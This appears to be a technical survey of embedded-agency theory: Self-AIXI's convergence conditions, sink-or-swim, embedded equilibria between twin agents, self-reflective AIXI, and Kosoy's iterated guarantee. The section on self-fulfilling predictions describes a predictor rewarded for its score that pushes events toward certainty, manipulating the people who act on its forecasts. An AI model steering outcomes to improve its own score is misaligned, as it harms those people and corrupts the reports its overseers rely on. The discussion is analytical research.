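In the Alignment Forum post *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes a problem called "sink or swim". An agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

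Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and sinking 0. The agent faces the same choice every day, knows these values, and cares only about the current day. Its mixture contains four policies, one for each combination of staying or jumping and, once in the water, swimming or sinking. The prior treats the two choices as independent and gives swimming probability s.

Self-AIXI values jumping at s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0 = s. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action once it is in the water, so it values jumping at 1.

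| | s = 0.6 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of jumping for AIXI | 1 | 1 |
| Value of jumping for Self-AIXI | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Self-AIXI's choice | Jump | Stay |
| Predicted chance of swimming the next day | 1 | 0.4 |

With s = 0.6, the agent jumps, finds that swimming is better than sinking, and swims. Only one of the four policies fits these actions, so from then on the agent values jumping as highly as AIXI does. With s = 0.4, the agent stays on the shore. It would swim if it fell in, but it learns nothing about this by staying, so it stays every day.

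### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's policy becomes as good as AIXI's in the long run. More exactly, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best attainable value, both calculated with ξ, approaches zero. The theorem has three conditions:

- The true environment has positive weight in ξ.
- Self-AIXI's own policy has positive weight in ζ.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy".

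The third condition concerns Δ(h), the value the agent would lose after history h by acting as ζ predicts instead of optimally. From some time on, the largest expected Δ that any action could produce one step later must be at most 1 + α times the expected Δ at that step when the agent acts as usual. Here 1 + α is less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor.

The proof has two steps. Since ζ includes the agent's own policy, its predictions converge to the agent's actual behaviour. Optimising the current action therefore gains less and less over simply doing what ζ predicts, and eventually the expected gain stays below any chosen β. The loss Δ is at most this gain plus γ times the loss one step later, after the worst action. If δ is the largest expected loss from that time on, then

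δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, so δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the loss is at most about 18β, which goes to zero as β does.

The agent that stays on its island meets the first two conditions, because "stay, but swim if in the water" is one of its four policies. It fails the third because, on any day, the remaining loss is 0 after staying and 0.6 after jumping, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 0.6.

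Catt and colleagues conjecture that the third condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion, because it amounts to the agent knowing, without ever having jumped, that it would swim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the condition fails for mixtures that use Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, as AIXI does. If so, the theorem is valid but doesn't cover the universal agents that motivated it.

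The second condition is a version of the grain-of-truth problem, because adding the agent's policy to the class changes ζ, which can in turn change the policy. Catt et al. left open which interesting classes contain the agent's policy. Meulemans et al. and Wyeth et al. both showed that reflective oracles provide such a class.

The theorem measures value by the agent's own beliefs. For Self-AIXI to match AIXI's performance in the true environment, ξ must also learn to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy. Self-AIXI might never gather the necessary evidence, because it may act differently from AIXI.

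### One prediction for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions change only the weights on policies, and its percepts change only the weights on environments. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. They call a probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts a "universe", and their agent has a single mixture ρ over universes λ. It updates twice in each cycle:

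w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

In the first update, the agent treats its own action as evidence about everything else in the universe, including other agents. When the agent considers an action, it uses ρ(e | h, a), which already reflects this evidence. It therefore follows evidential decision theory, and its beliefs vary with the policy it is considering, as in Dennis's agent-referential reading. A causal version would leave out the first update.

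The joint mixture makes a difference only if the prior links the agent's policy to its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior treats them as independent, the agent acts exactly like one with separate mixtures. They give two reasons to expect a link. Several AI agents may run the same base model, and agents that developed separately may have found the same solution to a problem. A prior that favours short descriptions also creates a link, because the description of a universe with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar complexity.

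### Two copies that don't know they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents care only about the current round. The payoffs are the same as in Dennis's version, where an agent gains 1 by defecting and 2 if its opponent cooperates. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

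Let q be the current probability that the opponent is a copy, and c the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate. An agent that considers cooperating expects its opponent to cooperate with probability q + (1 − q)c. If it considers defecting, this drops to (1 − q)c. The expected payoffs are

- cooperate: 2q + 2(1 − q)c
- defect: 1 + 2(1 − q)c

Cooperating is better whenever q is above one half.

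In fact the agents are copies, so they always make the same move. If α is below one half, they start by defecting. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent who does the same. Two copies produce k rounds of mutual defection with probability m_k, but two independent policies do so with probability m_k². After k such rounds,

q = α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k).

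Suppose α = 0.1 and m_k = 0.05 + 0.95/2^k. Then q rises from 0.1 to about 0.40 after three rounds and 0.504 after four. The agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate in every later round.

The agents never switch to cooperating if α is too small. Let m be the limit of m_k, i.e. the prior probability of a policy that keeps defecting forever. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents eventually cooperate if α is above m/(1 + m), about 0.048 here, and otherwise always defect. They argue that a preference for short descriptions supports a large α. But this preference also gives more weight to "always defect", a very short program, and so raises the threshold.

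### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium holds the other players' policies fixed when one player considers changing its own. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives for agents whose beliefs link their own actions to those of others.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own mixture ρ, and its predictions of what actually happens are correct, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can be wrong. An embedded equilibrium replaces those beliefs with a "dependency distribution", which specifies how the others would act if the agent departed from its policy. For example, if all the agents share the same parameters, changing one agent's policy changes the others' policies too. If the dependency distribution instead keeps the other policies fixed, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual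 cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is never a Nash equilibrium.

The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the players know their payoffs and see every move. It requires each agent's mixture to give positive weight to the true universe and positive probability to every finite history. Under these conditions, the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all use the same mixture, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

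In more general problems, where agents must also learn the rewards and may see only part of what happens, the guarantee implies little about performance. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent may expect disaster from any change in its behaviour and so never test that belief, like the players of matching pennies in the previous section. In this setting, even an agent with separate mixtures can learn to cooperate with its twin. It comes to believe that the environment copies its action, which is false but leads it to predict the twin's action correctly.

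The convergence theorems assume that the true universe has positive weight, and Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions that satisfy this assumption. One extends the work on reflective oracles. The other uses a new oracle that answers queries about ρ, a mixture of programs that can themselves query the oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists and call the resulting ρ a reflective universal inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, it assigns no weight to outputs from programs that never produce any. However, all agents must use the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which rules out planning over an unlimited future.

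Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that need an off-policy condition like Self-AIXI's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon keeps growing don't need this condition. In sink or swim, planning two steps ahead is enough, because the agent then finds that it would choose to swim.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, also predicts actions and percepts with one mixture, which he builds with a reflective oracle. The agent plans one step ahead. It estimates the reward to expect after each possible action, using the mixture to predict everything that follows, including its own later actions. Meulemans and colleagues first study agents that instead plan their whole future and ignore the mixture's predictions of their own actions.

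Wyeth prefers one-step planning because an agent may not control all of its future actions. His example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms because it always plans to behave properly next time. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that it misbehaves there, and stay out. But doubting its own future actions can also keep it on the island in sink or swim, and Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is unavoidable.

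He also argues that, with a reflective oracle, joint and separate mixtures differ little. Each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it, so an agent that starts with one can learn what the other assumes. But a constant factor can still matter. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prior weight α determines whether two copies of an agent end up cooperating or defecting forever.

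Wyeth proposed a theorem to replace the off-policy condition. Under this theorem, an agent's policy is nearly optimal if the agent is sufficiently confident that it follows that policy in the true environment. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Sink or swim shows why. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay, and the agent is 99 per cent sure of this but gives 1 per cent probability to a policy that jumps and sinks. When it considers jumping, it treats the jump as evidence about its policy. This rules out the policy that stays, so the agent expects to sink if it jumps. It therefore stays, and would do so even if it were 99.99 per cent sure.

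### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also influence events because people act on it. *Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, describes an imagined AI system that predicts events in an office where Bob suspects Alice of plotting against him. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Either prediction comes true, and *Predictors as Agents* argues that a system trained only for accuracy would choose whichever outcome is easier to predict, even if it is worse for everyone involved.

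The essay's author later concluded that this argument was wrong. Suppose the system gives the denunciation a probability of 70 per cent, and that prediction makes the denunciation happen 70 per cent of the time. The prediction matches the observed frequency, so training does not push it to change, although it might drift. The author expects the system to favour outcomes that are simple for it to represent, but not to steer towards better accuracy scores.

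The correction holds for ordinary training, which treats the data as fixed, but it doesn't remove the danger when reinforcement learning rewards the system for its score, including any effect its predictions have on that score. The system can then gain by changing the probability of the event. When a forecast makes itself true, forecasts of 0 and 1 score best, as in the earlier example of published forecasts, so the reward pushes the system towards making one outcome certain.

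Self-AIXI has no such incentive because it updates its self-model by Bayes' rule, but a pessimistic prediction can still trap it, as on the island. Catt and colleagues also warn that their guarantees no longer hold if a designer replaces the Bayesian self-model with a black-box predictor.

### Kosoy's iterated guarantee

In 2019, Kosoy sketched a guarantee that would protect against bad self-fulfilling predictions. It builds on iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to train each version of an AI system on what people can achieve with the previous version's help. In Kosoy's setting, the agent acts only by making predictions about future observations, which affect what happens, for example because a user reads them. The agent never sees its reward, but it knows two things about it:

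- If it always makes an empty prediction, its expected utility is at least some constant.
- If it shows samples of the next n steps as they would unfold under a policy with expected utility u, its own expected utility is at least F(u, n).

The function F(u, n) is at most u when u is low and greater than u when u is high enough. A user who sees a competent future can improve on it, but seeing a poor one may not help.

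The guarantee is self-referential because each policy predicts the results of another policy of the same kind. The first policy makes empty predictions, the second predicts what would happen under the first, the third predicts what would happen under the second, and so on. If the first policy is good enough, the guaranteed utility rises with each successive policy.

A simple function with the right shape, for utilities between 0 and 1, is

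F(u, n) = uⁿ / (uⁿ + (1 − u)ⁿ).

It raises the odds u/(1 − u) to the power n, so the threshold is one half. With n = 2, the guarantees are:

| Rounds | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The values in the second column are only lower bounds, and the agent can always return to empty predictions, so performance need not fall. Kosoy also suggests that F(F(u, n), m) should be roughly F(u, nm) when u is large. In this example the two are exactly equal, so four rounds with two-step samples give the same guarantee as one round with 16-step samples.

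Accurate self-prediction alone would not guarantee a good outcome. If the agent correctly predicts the future under its own policy, the second assumption requires only that u be at least F(u, n). With this F and n = 2, that holds for any utility up to one half, and for 1. The agent could therefore bring about a bad future by predicting it. The guarantee has to come from a good starting point and the successive improvements.

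Kosoy stated the goal as a regret bound, a limit on how far a learning agent falls short of this standard, but didn't prove one. Kosoy expected any such bound to be fairly weak without further assumptions, because the penalty for wrong predictions grows with their total variation distance from the truth. This distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee for one round drops to F(u, n) − d. In the example, F(0.51, 2) is about 0.52, so a distance of 0.01 cancels the whole gain.

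Total variation distance is also a strict measure for text. Two predictions with the same meaning but different wording can be as far apart as two that contradict each other. Kosoy suggested assuming that similar predictions lead to similar utilities, which would allow a less strict distance. This requires a measure of similarity, which Kosoy tentatively proposed basing on how people rewrite texts into equivalent ones.
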